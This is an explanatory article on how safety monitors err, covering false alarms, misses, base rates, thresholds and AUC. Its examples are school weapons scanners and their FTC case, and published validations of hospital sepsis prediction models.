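# False alarms, missed threats and unstable outputs in AI safety monitoring

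## How a safety monitor works and the two ways it can be wrong

A safety monitor is an AI system that watches a stream of cases and marks some as dangerous. Hospitals use monitors to check patient records for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in its early hours. Schools use them to scan students for weapons at the door, companies to detect intruders on their networks, and AI developers to screen user requests for attempts to do serious harm. In all of these settings, most cases are harmless, a few are threats (cases that really are dangerous), and the staff cannot check every case by hand.

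A monitor can be wrong in two ways. It can raise an alarm on a harmless case (a false alarm) or raise no alarm on a threat (a miss). A miss can lead to a death. A false alarm takes up staff time and puts a harmless person through an unnecessary search or treatment. For a given monitor, lowering one error rate usually raises the other. Both rates depend on the software, its training data, the place where it runs, the threats that arise there and the people who answer its alarms.

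### From sensor to search

A student entering an American high school might walk through an Evolv Express, a scanner that Evolv Technology sells to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The scanner emits low-frequency electromagnetic fields and detects the size, shape and composition of the objects the student is carrying, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), which Ferguson wrote as a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. Software then compares the reading with stored weapon signatures, as The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023) describes.

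In a monitor of this kind, the comparison produces a risk score, which is higher the more the case resembles a threat. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is at or above an alarm threshold. Evolv's customers can adjust the scanner's sensitivity, and turning it up effectively lowers the threshold. If the alarm goes off, a light shows red and a member of staff checks the student's bag.

That last step is also part of the system, and it can go badly even when the machine works as intended. In the Hemet school district in California, false alarms delayed morning entry, and many students went back through the scanner two or three times. The Intercept found that an Evolv customer manager had advised the district by email that staff "only need to clear the threat(s)" and did not need to find out what had set off the alarm.

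A hospital monitor follows the same steps but uses a patient's record instead of sensor data. It estimates the risk of sepsis from blood pressure and laboratory results, and pages a nurse if the risk is above a certain level.

### The four possible outcomes

Suppose a monitor looks at 100,000 cases, and 100 of them are threats. It raises an alarm on 90% of the threats and on 1% of the harmless cases. Every case then falls into one of four boxes:

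| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 90 catches | 10 misses | 100 |
| Harmless case | 999 false alarms | 98,901 correct silences | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of threats that set off an alarm, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that set off no alarm, here 98,901 out of 99,900, or 99%, and the false-alarm rate is the remaining 1%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are threats, here 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%.

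A guard who has just heard an alarm needs to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are real threats. Here the PPV is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%, so about eleven in twelve alarms are false, even though the monitor's other numbers look good.

A 1% false-alarm rate means that the monitor flags 1% of harmless cases, not that 1% of its alarms are false. Because there are 999 harmless cases for every threat, it raises about ten false alarms per threat. Overall accuracy is even less useful, since a broken monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9% of cases, compared with 98.99% for this one, and would miss every threat.

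### Why rare threats make most alarms false

The general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

This calculation is perhaps easier to follow in odds. Before the alarm, the odds that a case is a threat are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 90% over 1%, or 90. The odds after the alarm are 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. The alarm is strong evidence, since it raises the risk from 0.1% to about 8%, but the case is still probably harmless because threats are so rare to begin with.

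Holding the monitor fixed and changing only how common threats are gives very different results:

| Threats in 100,000 cases | Catches | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Raising the monitor's sensitivity barely helps here. Even if it caught all 100 threats in the original example, the PPV would rise only to 9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

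Field figures from Evolv scanners fit this pattern, and most are worse than the example. New York City tried the scanners in its subway in 2024, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns. If every knife set off an alarm, about 9% of the alarms were real. That is close to the worked example, but the underlying rates were different. The false-alarm rate was over 4%, and knives were much more common than one in a thousand.

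In schools, a far smaller share of alerts has been real. Dorchester County in Maryland had 250 false alarms for every real hit between September 2021 and June 2022, The Intercept reports from internal district records. A pilot at six Baltimore schools produced more than 17,500 alerts from more than 73,000 scans, and staff found ten weapons, according to the local news site Baltimore Fishbowl. The site also quotes the district as saying that weapons were found in 1% of alerts, which must be an arithmetic error, because ten in 17,500 is about 0.06%, or one alert in 1,750.

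### The threshold as a choice between errors

School leaders can reduce false alarms by lowering a weapons detector's sensitivity, but they then risk missing guns and knives, as the school safety consultant Kenneth Trump points out in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026). This happens because the scores of threats and harmless cases overlap. For example, a laptop can score higher than a small knife. With any threshold in that overlap, some harmless cases score above it and some threats score below it.

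Statisticians show this with the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the monitor along the curve. A better sensor or model raises the whole curve. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

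AUC is the figure developers most like to quote, but it does not account for the base rate. The simplest curve through the worked example (two straight lines that meet at 1% false alarms and 90% sensitivity) has an AUC of 0.945. That looks excellent, yet eleven in twelve alarms would still be false.

To choose a sensible threshold, you also need to know whether the monitor is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the observed frequency of threats. If it is, one in ten of the cases it scores at 10% is a threat. A monitor can rank cases well without being calibrated. For example, halving every score of a calibrated monitor would leave the order of the cases and the AUC unchanged, but the scores would then be too low.

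With calibrated scores, the threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the risk that a case is a threat, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that an alarm would have averted. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, since the alarm is wasted if the case is harmless. Silence has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper option when

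p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm when the probability of harm is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. It should therefore raise an alarm on a case that is 98% likely to be harmless, because the 2% chance of harm is above the threshold.

If a miss counts as much as 99 false alarms, the monitor in the worked example does quite well. With each false alarm counted as one unit, its 999 false alarms and 10 misses total 1,989 units (999 + 990). Without a monitor, the 100 missed threats would total 9,900 units, and searching everybody would mean 99,900 pointless searches, or 99,900 units. So a PPV of 8% doesn't prove that a monitor is bad or that someone has set it wrongly. The 8% is also an average over all the alarms. For cases right at the threshold the ratio is much worse, with 99 false alarms for each extra threat caught,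 and the rule accepts this because a miss counts as much as 99 false alarms.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how bad a miss is assumed to be compared with a false alarm. A threshold of 10% makes sense only if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 50% only if the two are equally bad. The setting on a school's scanner therefore implies how many bag searches the school board would accept to prevent one stabbing, though few boards would want to state that number.

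A serious objection to this rule is that it treats C_false as a constant, whereas the cost of a false alarm grows with the number of alarms. Responses also cost money from the start. The Granite School District in Utah pays 280,000 dollars for a four-year lease of its scanners and 250,000 dollars a year for the security staff who run them, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. The staff therefore cost about three and a half times as much a year as the scanners.

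### The Evolv scanners in Utica

The school district of Utica, New York, bought Evolv scanners for 13 schools in 2022. At a parents' night that October, a law enforcement officer walked through a scanner twice with his service revolver without setting off the alarm. The system did sound an alarm for a seven-year-old's lunch box, which it identified as a bomb. On 31 October, a student carried a knife through the scanner at Proctor High School and stabbed another student repeatedly. The knife was seven inches long according to the FTC's announcement of its later case against Evolv, and more than nine according to the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*.

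The FTC alleged that after the stabbing, school officials increased the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. KSL and the technology site Gizmodo both report that the rate had doubled, so it must have been around 25% before. The FTC's announcement does not define the 50%, but it almost certainly means that half of the harmless people who walked through set off an alarm. If it meant that half of the alarms were false, the PPV would be 50%, which is better than any of the field figures above and would be weak grounds for a complaint.

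The FTC and The Intercept give conflicting accounts of the sensitivity setting in use when Evolv's system missed the knife. According to the FTC, the setting was moderate, so a lower threshold might have caught the knife. The Intercept reports that Evolv told the district to switch to the highest sensitivity after the revolver incident, which was before the stabbing. If the district followed that advice, the system missed the knife at its most sensitive setting, and no choice of threshold would have helped.

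Other evidence suggests that the scanner missed knives because of its sensor as well as the setting. Utica kept the scanners in its other schools, and the superintendent, Brian Nolan, told the BBC that three more knives had since turned up there. Staff learned of all three from reports, and the students said they had walked straight through the scanners. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reports that the scanner detected 58% of knives in a 2021 field test at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. The BBC cites what looks like the same result, with 42% of large knives missed in 24 walk-throughs. That is only ten misses, and with so few trials the true miss rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to about three-fifths. Even a miss rate of a quarter would contradict the maker's claim that the scanner would detect all weapons.

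The scanners do catch some weapons. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) mentions that police arrested a student in January 2025 after Evolv's system led them to a loaded gun in his backpack. NBC Chicago reports that scanners at five high schools in Rockford, Illinois, found five knives but also repeatedly gave false alarms on things like laptops.

### The Federal Trade Commission's complaint

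The FTC brought its case in November 2024, alleging that Evolv had deceived customers by advertising that the Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and do both more accurately than a metal detector. According to Ferguson's summary of the main technical allegation, the scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings. Higher settings could detect them more reliably, but raised the false-alarm rate to as much as 50%. Evolv had in effect advertised the detection rate of a high setting together with the false-alarm rate of a low one.

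In a passage of the complaint quoted by the lawyer Yaron Dori, the FTC called the difference between Evolv's "weapons detection" and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", since the scanners detect only metallic things and harmless metal can set them off. The scores overlap so much because school bags contain a lot of harmless metal.

In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to detect more knives. According to the FTC, the company said this setting would still miss some knives, would cause more false alarms and might require extra staff. Evolv also advised schools to divert harmless items by hand, for instance on conveyor belts, which removes confusing objects from the scan instead of changing the threshold. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, students hold their Chromebooks above their heads as they walk through so that staff can see what triggered the sensors,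 Blad reports. Both measures seem sensible, but they bring back the procedures that customers had paid to avoid, as the FTC pointed out in its complaint.

A court entered the settlement on 5 December 2024. Under the order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make claims about detection or false-alarm rates only if it has competent and reliable evidence. It also had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no trial tested them. The company stressed, in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". Blad reports that five of the 65 districts offered the chance to cancel did so. The low number of cancellations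 is weak evidence that the scanners work, since a district may keep its scanners because it has no money to replace them. Utica's superintendent gave the BBC that reason for keeping them in 12 schools.

### What Baltimore's numbers leave out

Baltimore City went on from its pilot to install the scanners in 27 high schools. School officials told a city council committee that the system handles about 14,000 entries each morning and that roughly 30% of them trigger an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools has city*. That makes about 4,200 alerts a day, or some 750,000 over a school year of 180 days. Nearly all came from laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners detected no weapons in the whole of the previous school year, and one BB gun in the current one. (WCBM's *Baltimore City Schools says AI weapons detection technology only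 used at school*, on the same hearing, has no "guns" for the previous year, which would leave room for a knife.)

These figures are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, at close to 30%, but not the miss rate. Sensitivity is catches divided by catches plus misses, and there were no catches. The district's records would look the same whether no student carried a weapon in, making sensitivity undefined, or five students did without setting off an alarm, making it 0%.

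The school system's chief of staff, Allison Perkins-Cohen, said the scanners seem to be "serving as a deterrent". The pilot found about one weapon in every 7,300 scans. At that rate, a full year at 27 schools would have turned up more than 300 weapons, but the scanners found fewer. Deterrence could explain the drop, but so could students learning to bring weapons in by another door, or a narrower definition of a weapon. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to carry test weapons through the scanners or search a sample of the students who set off no alarm.

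## What counts as an error, and why misses are hard to count

Baltimore's school officials could not calculate a miss rate, the share of threats that a monitor misses, because they knew of no threats. Accuracy can be hard to measure even in hospitals, which seem better placed to do it. A patient with untreated sepsis usually gets worse, doctors run tests, and researchers can later compare the recorded results with the monitor's scores. But for one widely used sepsis monitor, a single research team calculated an AUC of 0.87 and another of 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing, from the same group of patients in the same hospital.

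Neither figure was a mistake, because an error rate depends on choices people make before they count anything. They pick a reference standard, which is the procedure for deciding which cases were real threats. They decide whether to count patients or single predictions, and when an alarm must come to count as a catch. Someone also decides which cases to check, and often the ward staff do this long before any researcher arrives.

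### The 2021 Michigan study

The monitor is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems supplies with its electronic health record software. Several times an hour, the first version adds up weighted facts about a patient and turns the total into a score from 0 to 100. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared these scores with past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Hundreds of US hospitals already had the model by then.

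The records covered 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, and 2,552 of them involved sepsis. With the alarm threshold at 6, the model raised an alarm in 18% of hospitalisations and missed 67% of the septic ones. The remaining boxes follow by subtraction:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
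| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The PPV was 12%, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. With a sensitivity of 33% and a false-alarm rate of 17%, an alarm roughly doubled the odds of sepsis. In the invented example earlier, an alarm multiplied the odds by 90. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own information sheet.

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital would do before launch. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. MedCity News (2021) reports that Epic also pointed to a preprint from University of Colorado Health in which the model was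 more accurate than the hospitals' existing warning score.

A higher threshold would cut the false alarms, but it could only increase the share of septic patients the model missed, which was already 67%. The choice of threshold also can't explain the gap in AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on it. TechTarget described a later study that tried thresholds of 8 to 10. At those thresholds, the model missed a higher share of true cases, and clinicians had typically acted on a suspected infection one to two and a half hours before the score reached the threshold.

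Epic's better argument concerned 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. The Michigan team presented them as a sign of weakness because they made up only 7% of the septic patients, while Epic presented them as people whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Both descriptions are accurate. The model raised 6,971 alarms to find those 183, or about 38 for each patient who stood to gain. That many alarms could be acceptable if each leads to a quick look at the chart and excessive if each leads to a course of antibiotics.

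### Which patients had sepsis

No single test can settle whether a patient has sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed the gap between the two AUCs largely on how Epic had defined sepsis. He explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. Epic had also dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would probably never have been billed for it, and so would have counted as not having sepsis.

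Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. The Michigan standard also relied partly on diagnosis codes. A patient counted as septic after meeting the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or after receiving a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. Requiring clinical evidence alongside the code seems a clear improvement on using codes alone.

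A cleaner test keeps the patients and scores the same and changes only the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They used version 2 of the Epic model, which combines many small decision trees, and had trained it on local records. The study covered 198,494 hospital encounters, including emergency visits that ended without admission.

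| Definition of sepsis | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | PPV at a balanced threshold | Median warning before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (research) | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 (hospital quality reporting) | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event (public health surveillance) | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

More than twice as many patients count as septic under Sepsis-3 as under SEP-1, although their condition is the same. SEP-1 gives the best AUC but a much lower PPV than Sepsis-3, mostly because it counts fewer patients as septic, so more alarms count as false. A vendor could quote the AUC of 0.94 and a critic the PPV of 5.9% to describe the same software on the same wards.

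Each definition serves a different purpose, so no fact about the patients can determine which row is right. According to Dutta and colleagues, Sepsis-3's infection criteria are more sensitive and less specific than the Adult Sepsis Event's when reviewers compare both with full medical records. A hospital might reasonably prefer the looser standard if it wants its nurses to catch infections early, but it would probably want the stricter one for comparing death rates between hospitals.

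### Scores before and after the doctors act

A prediction is only useful if it arrives before staff have reached the same conclusion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, checked how much of the first Epic model's accuracy came from scores that came this early. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each hospitalisation, they took the highest score up to a cut-off point, then moved the cut-off earlier.

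| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate measurement (a blood test that helps doctors judge how ill the patient is). Before clinicians had ordered any of these, the PPV was 5%, the same as the base rate, so a nurse learned nothing from an alarm at that stage.

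This may happen because the model takes antibiotics as one of its inputs. A doctor suspects an infection and orders tests and drugs. The orders enter the record, raising the score and setting off an alarm. Some hours later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, and the researcher counts the alarm as a successful early detection. In 85% of the septic hospitalisations, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, said in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's data probably encodes the clinicians' suspicion. Machine learning researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer.

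The AUC fell most, to 0.53, when only scores from before the blood culture order were counted. With a cut-off at the fluids order, it was still 0.61. That makes sense, since doctors tend to order a culture when they already suspect sepsis.

Leakage explains only part of the drop in AUC. Predicting earlier is harder for any model because there is less data: the typical septic patient had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders and used data such as vital signs and past visits. Its AUC also dropped, from 0.60 to 0.51. By this rough comparison, more than half of the 0.15 drop in Epic's AUC came from predicting earlier, and the rest came from losing the clues in doctors' orders.

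The cut-off is also strict. In nearly half of the hospitalisations with sepsis, the first sign of treatment was a lactate measurement, and a doctor who orders one may still be undecided. An alarm an hour later could influence the decision. The model's practical value before the criteria were met therefore probably lies between 0.47 and 0.62. Both Michigan studies also come from one hospital system over overlapping dates, so their similar results of 0.62 and 0.63 confirm each other less than independent results would.

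Version 2 appears to have improved on this. Dutta and colleagues repeated the test and found no drop in AUC for Sepsis-3 when they kept only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics were ordered. With the cut-off at the lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They still concluded that performance had not significantly degraded, which seems inconsistent with a fall of that size. However, precision rose at the same cut-off, so the mix of patients had probably changed too, and leakage may not have caused the fall.

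Even the formal onset may be the wrong moment to measure from. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and suggested when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Version 2's median warning of 3.4 hours looks late by comparison. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different patients, but an alarm can count as early in a study and still come after a good doctor would have started antibiotics.

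### One score per patient or every score

A sepsis monitor makes dozens of predictions about the same patient in a day. Most published studies keep only each patient's highest score, because the alarm goes off if any score reaches the threshold. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Tufts Medical Center, compares this method with one that assesses the predictions hour by hour.

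The study used version 2 of the Epic model without local training. The data came from 31,951 hospitalisations, including emergency visits, at three hospitals between August and October 2024. Of these, 1,049 (3.3%) involved sepsis. The threshold was 25, Epic's recommended starting point.

To count by patient, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before onset if the patient developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay if not. To count by prediction, they went through each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission, and compared the highest score of the previous two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight. They then averaged the results over all the hours, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

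| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

Taking the highest score favours the monitor in several ways. First, picking the right eight hours requires knowing when sepsis began, which nobody on the ward knows. If a patient set off an alarm on Monday and developed sepsis on Thursday, Monday's alarm falls outside the window and isn't counted, although a nurse had to answer it.

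Repeated alarms for the same patient also count only once, so a healthy patient who crosses the threshold ten times counts as a single false alarm. A septic patient counts as a catch if even one score in the window reaches 25.

Length of stay also matters, because the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, by chance alone. At Tufts the typical patient without sepsis left after 4.7 hours, which gives about 19 scores at one every 15 minutes. A septic patient's eight-hour window has room for 32. If all 51 scores were random numbers, each would be equally likely to be the highest, so the highest would belong to the septic patient 32 times out of 51. Scores that contain no information would therefore give an AUC of about 0.63. The real effect must be smaller, since neighbouring scores resemble each other and many septic patients fell ill too soon after arrival to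 have eight hours of scores.

The resulting AUC combines sensitivity over the eight hours before onset with specificity over an entire stay. Tuttle and colleagues point out that each can be interpreted separately, but the two together do not correspond to any decision a clinician faces.

The bias can also make a monitor look worse than it is. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues tested a different model on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. Patients without sepsis tended to have longer series of scores, which gave them more chances of a high score and lowered the AUC. When the researchers matched the two groups by series length, the AUC based on each patient's highest score rose by 0.08. The bias ran the other way at Tufts, probably because it had a great many short emergency visits.

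The gap at Tufts is also unusually wide. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.89 by encounter and 0.84 by prediction over the same eight-hour horizon. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems and reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 by encounter. Tuttle and colleagues cite 0.75 to 0.85 by prediction for the same study. Local training may explain some of Mass General Brigham's advantage. Another possible reason is that the Tufts team calculated an AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged them. Sepsis mostly begins soon after arrival, when the model's scores are also highest. This pattern raises the AUC when all hours are pooled, and comparing patients at the same hour removes that effect.

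Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge limits to their study. They studied one regional health system and expect that local training would improve the model. They excluded some stays with gaps in the scores, and their definition of sepsis may have missed some cases. They note that the count by prediction also depends on the choice of windows, and that neither method fully settles how to judge a monitor of this kind. The AUC also varied with age, and it fell further when they simulated muting repeat alerts. The 24 false alerts for each true one do not translate directly into pages to a nurse, because the researchers looked back two hours at every hourly check and one high score can therefore count more than once.

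A hospital deciding whether to switch the monitor on can use the count by patient to estimate how many septic patients the monitor would flag at some point. The count by prediction is closer to what a nurse needs when deciding how far to trust an alarm that has just gone off.

### Misses that nobody records

The record omits some threats, and not at random, though all these calculations assume it is complete. Under the Tufts version of Sepsis-3, a patient counted as septic only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics and a bedside score of vital signs had also worsened. A patient whose infection nobody suspected had no culture, so the study could not count that patient as septic. If the monitor had also given the patient a low score, the study would have counted the absence of an alert as correct.

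The true answer is known only for cases that somebody chose to check, a problem called selective labels. The problem is worse when the monitor's alarms influence which cases get checked. For example, two patients may have the same infection, with one scoring just above the alarm threshold and the other just below. The alarm leads a nurse to examine the first, and tests confirm sepsis. Nobody tests the second, who goes home and sees another doctor two days later, so the monitor's records show it was right about both patients.

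A little algebra shows how misleading the record can get. Let s be the monitor's true sensitivity and d the share of its misses that come to light some other way. If staff confirm every threat that sets off an alarm, then

recorded sensitivity = s / (s + d × (1 − s))

If a monitor catches half of all threats and only one in ten of its misses is discovered, its recorded sensitivity is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. If no misses are discovered, its recorded sensitivity is 100%, however bad the monitor is. Finding more misses makes the same monitor look worse, so its operators have little reason to look for them.

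The value of d varies a lot between settings. Untreated sepsis often becomes obvious, so d is fairly high in a hospital. In a school it may be close to zero, because a student who carries a knife all day and takes it home leaves no trace.

Label leakage makes misses even harder to count. The first Epic model's scores depended partly on what doctors ordered, and so do most definitions of sepsis. When a doctor suspects an infection, the resulting orders raise both the score and the patient's chance of being classified as septic. The score and the classification will then agree quite well even if the model adds nothing, and patients whom doctors overlooked will be missing from both the model's alerts and the recorded sepsis cases.

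Researchers also leave cases out on purpose, usually for sensible reasons. The Tufts team excluded 119 hospitalisations in which the model made its first prediction only after sepsis had begun. Leaving these out is a fair way to judge the model, since it could not have given a warning in time. But a hospital that wants to know what share of all its sepsis cases would come with a warning needs to include them, which lowers the sensitivity from 62% to about 56%.

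### Correct alarms that look false

Suppose a monitor flags a patient who is about to develop sepsis. The doctor gives antibiotics, the infection clears and no organ fails. The patient never meets the criteria for sepsis, so the record shows a false alarm, and effective treatment has made the monitor look less accurate.

Suppose a sepsis monitor, with numbers close to those from Michigan, raises 100 alarms. Twelve are for patients who would go on to develop sepsis, and the monitor misses another 24 such patients. Its PPV is 12% and its sensitivity is 33%. If prompt treatment then prevents sepsis in 6 of the 12, the record will show 6 catches and 24 misses, for a PPV of 6% and a sensitivity of 20%. Both figures fall even though the alarms helped six people avoid a life-threatening illness. A developer who retrained the model on that record would also be training it to classify patients like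 those six as not at risk of sepsis.

The response to an alarm can also distort the record in the opposite direction. The Tufts definition of sepsis has three criteria, and two of them are orders for a culture and for antibiotics. If an alarm leads a cautious doctor to order both, and the patient's vital signs then worsen for an unrelated reason, the false alarm is counted as a true one. So the PPV of a monitor in daily use tends to come out too low when the reference standard depends on harm that treatment can prevent, and too high when the standard depends on what the staff did.

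It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The scores in the 2024 Michigan study came from a live system that could send alerts. Kamran and colleagues argue that this made little difference, because the earlier study at the same hospital had excluded hospitalisations eligible for alerts and found nearly the same AUC. That is reasonable for a monitor whose alarms mostly came after the doctors had acted, since those alarms could prevent little, but the argument applies less well to a monitor that speeds up treatment.

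*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examines what may be one such case, a sepsis alert for children in two emergency departments. After the alerts began, the average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes (a statistically borderline result), and children received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner. The model's measured performance was lower than the vendor had reported once the researchers accounted for the threshold and timing of the alerts. Sepsis that the alerts prevented could explain some of that shortfall, but is unlikely to explain much of it because treatment began only 10 to 17 minutes sooner.

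School scanners show the same problem more clearly. If Baltimore's scanners do persuade students to leave their weapons at home, the threats they prevent never enter the records, and only the false alarms remain.

### Silent running, random audits and planted threats

The simplest way to stop alarms from changing the outcome is silent running, in which the monitor scores real cases as they arrive but nobody who could act on the scores sees them. The Tufts study did this for eleven weeks and the Mass General Brigham study for five and a half months. The alarms therefore could not lead doctors to prevent the predicted sepsis or to pay more attention to flagged patients.

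But doctors still decide whom to test, so patients whom both they and the monitor overlook go uncounted. A silent trial also can't show how nurses will respond to real alarms. Dutta and colleagues warn that good statistics from a silent trial do not necessarily mean that patients will benefit. The protection also ends at launch, when alarms start to affect the record again.

To find the threats that everybody missed, someone has to check a random sample of the cases that set off no alarm. The sample needs to be random because staff who pick the cases themselves will tend to pick ones that already look suspicious. Misses can be too rare for such a check to find. In the Michigan data, about one in 18 of the patients without an alarm had sepsis, so a review of 200 charts would turn up around eleven. But in the worked example with 100 threats in 100,000 cases, there is one miss for every 9,900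 cases without an alarm, so a school that searched 200 bags would almost certainly find nothing and learn very little.

Checking more of the cases that scored just below the threshold helps auditors count misses, as long as they correct for the oversampling afterwards. But it won't find the threats that scored near zero, which are arguably the most worrying. An audit is also limited by its reference standard. For example, someone reviewing a patient's chart cannot see the result of a test that nobody ordered. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 randomly chosen records to confirm that their database queries and definitions worked. A sample of that size could not have measured a monitor's miss rate when threats make up 1% to 3% of cases.

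Planting test threats avoids the problem of rarity, because the tester knows the answer in advance and can create as many threats as needed. A guard who carries a knife through a scanner 24 times, as in the stadium test in Columbus, can estimate the scanner's sensitivity in an afternoon. The estimate applies only to that knife, carried in that way. Students who want to get a weapon past the scanner will try things the guard did not think of, and staff who recognise the tester may search more carefully than usual. Nobody can plant a case of sepsis in a hospital. A team could feed the software invented patient records, but these would reflect the team's own idea of what sepsis looks like, and the patients whom monitors miss are often the ones who don't fit that idea.

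## How biased training data produces unequal errors

A monitor's average error rates can hide large differences between groups of people. In the Tufts study, the sepsis model flagged 62% of septic patients overall, but Tuttle and colleagues found that it flagged only 35% of those under 34, compared with 67% of those over 69. It also raised false alarms for fewer than 1% of the younger patients without sepsis, but for 32% of the older ones.

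When error rates differ like this, people usually suspect biased training data. The labels may measure the wrong thing, a group may have too few examples, the records may reflect where people looked for threats rather than where threats occurred, or an irrelevant feature may coincide with the threat. But error rates can also differ when nothing is wrong with the data, and in those cases better data won't help.

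### A label that measures the wrong thing

Developers train a monitor on past cases labeled as threats or as harmless. Often nobody measured the danger itself, so the developers use a proxy label, a substitute that is easier to find in the records. If the proxy relates to the danger differently in different groups, the monitor can be wrong about the danger even when it predicts the proxy accurately.

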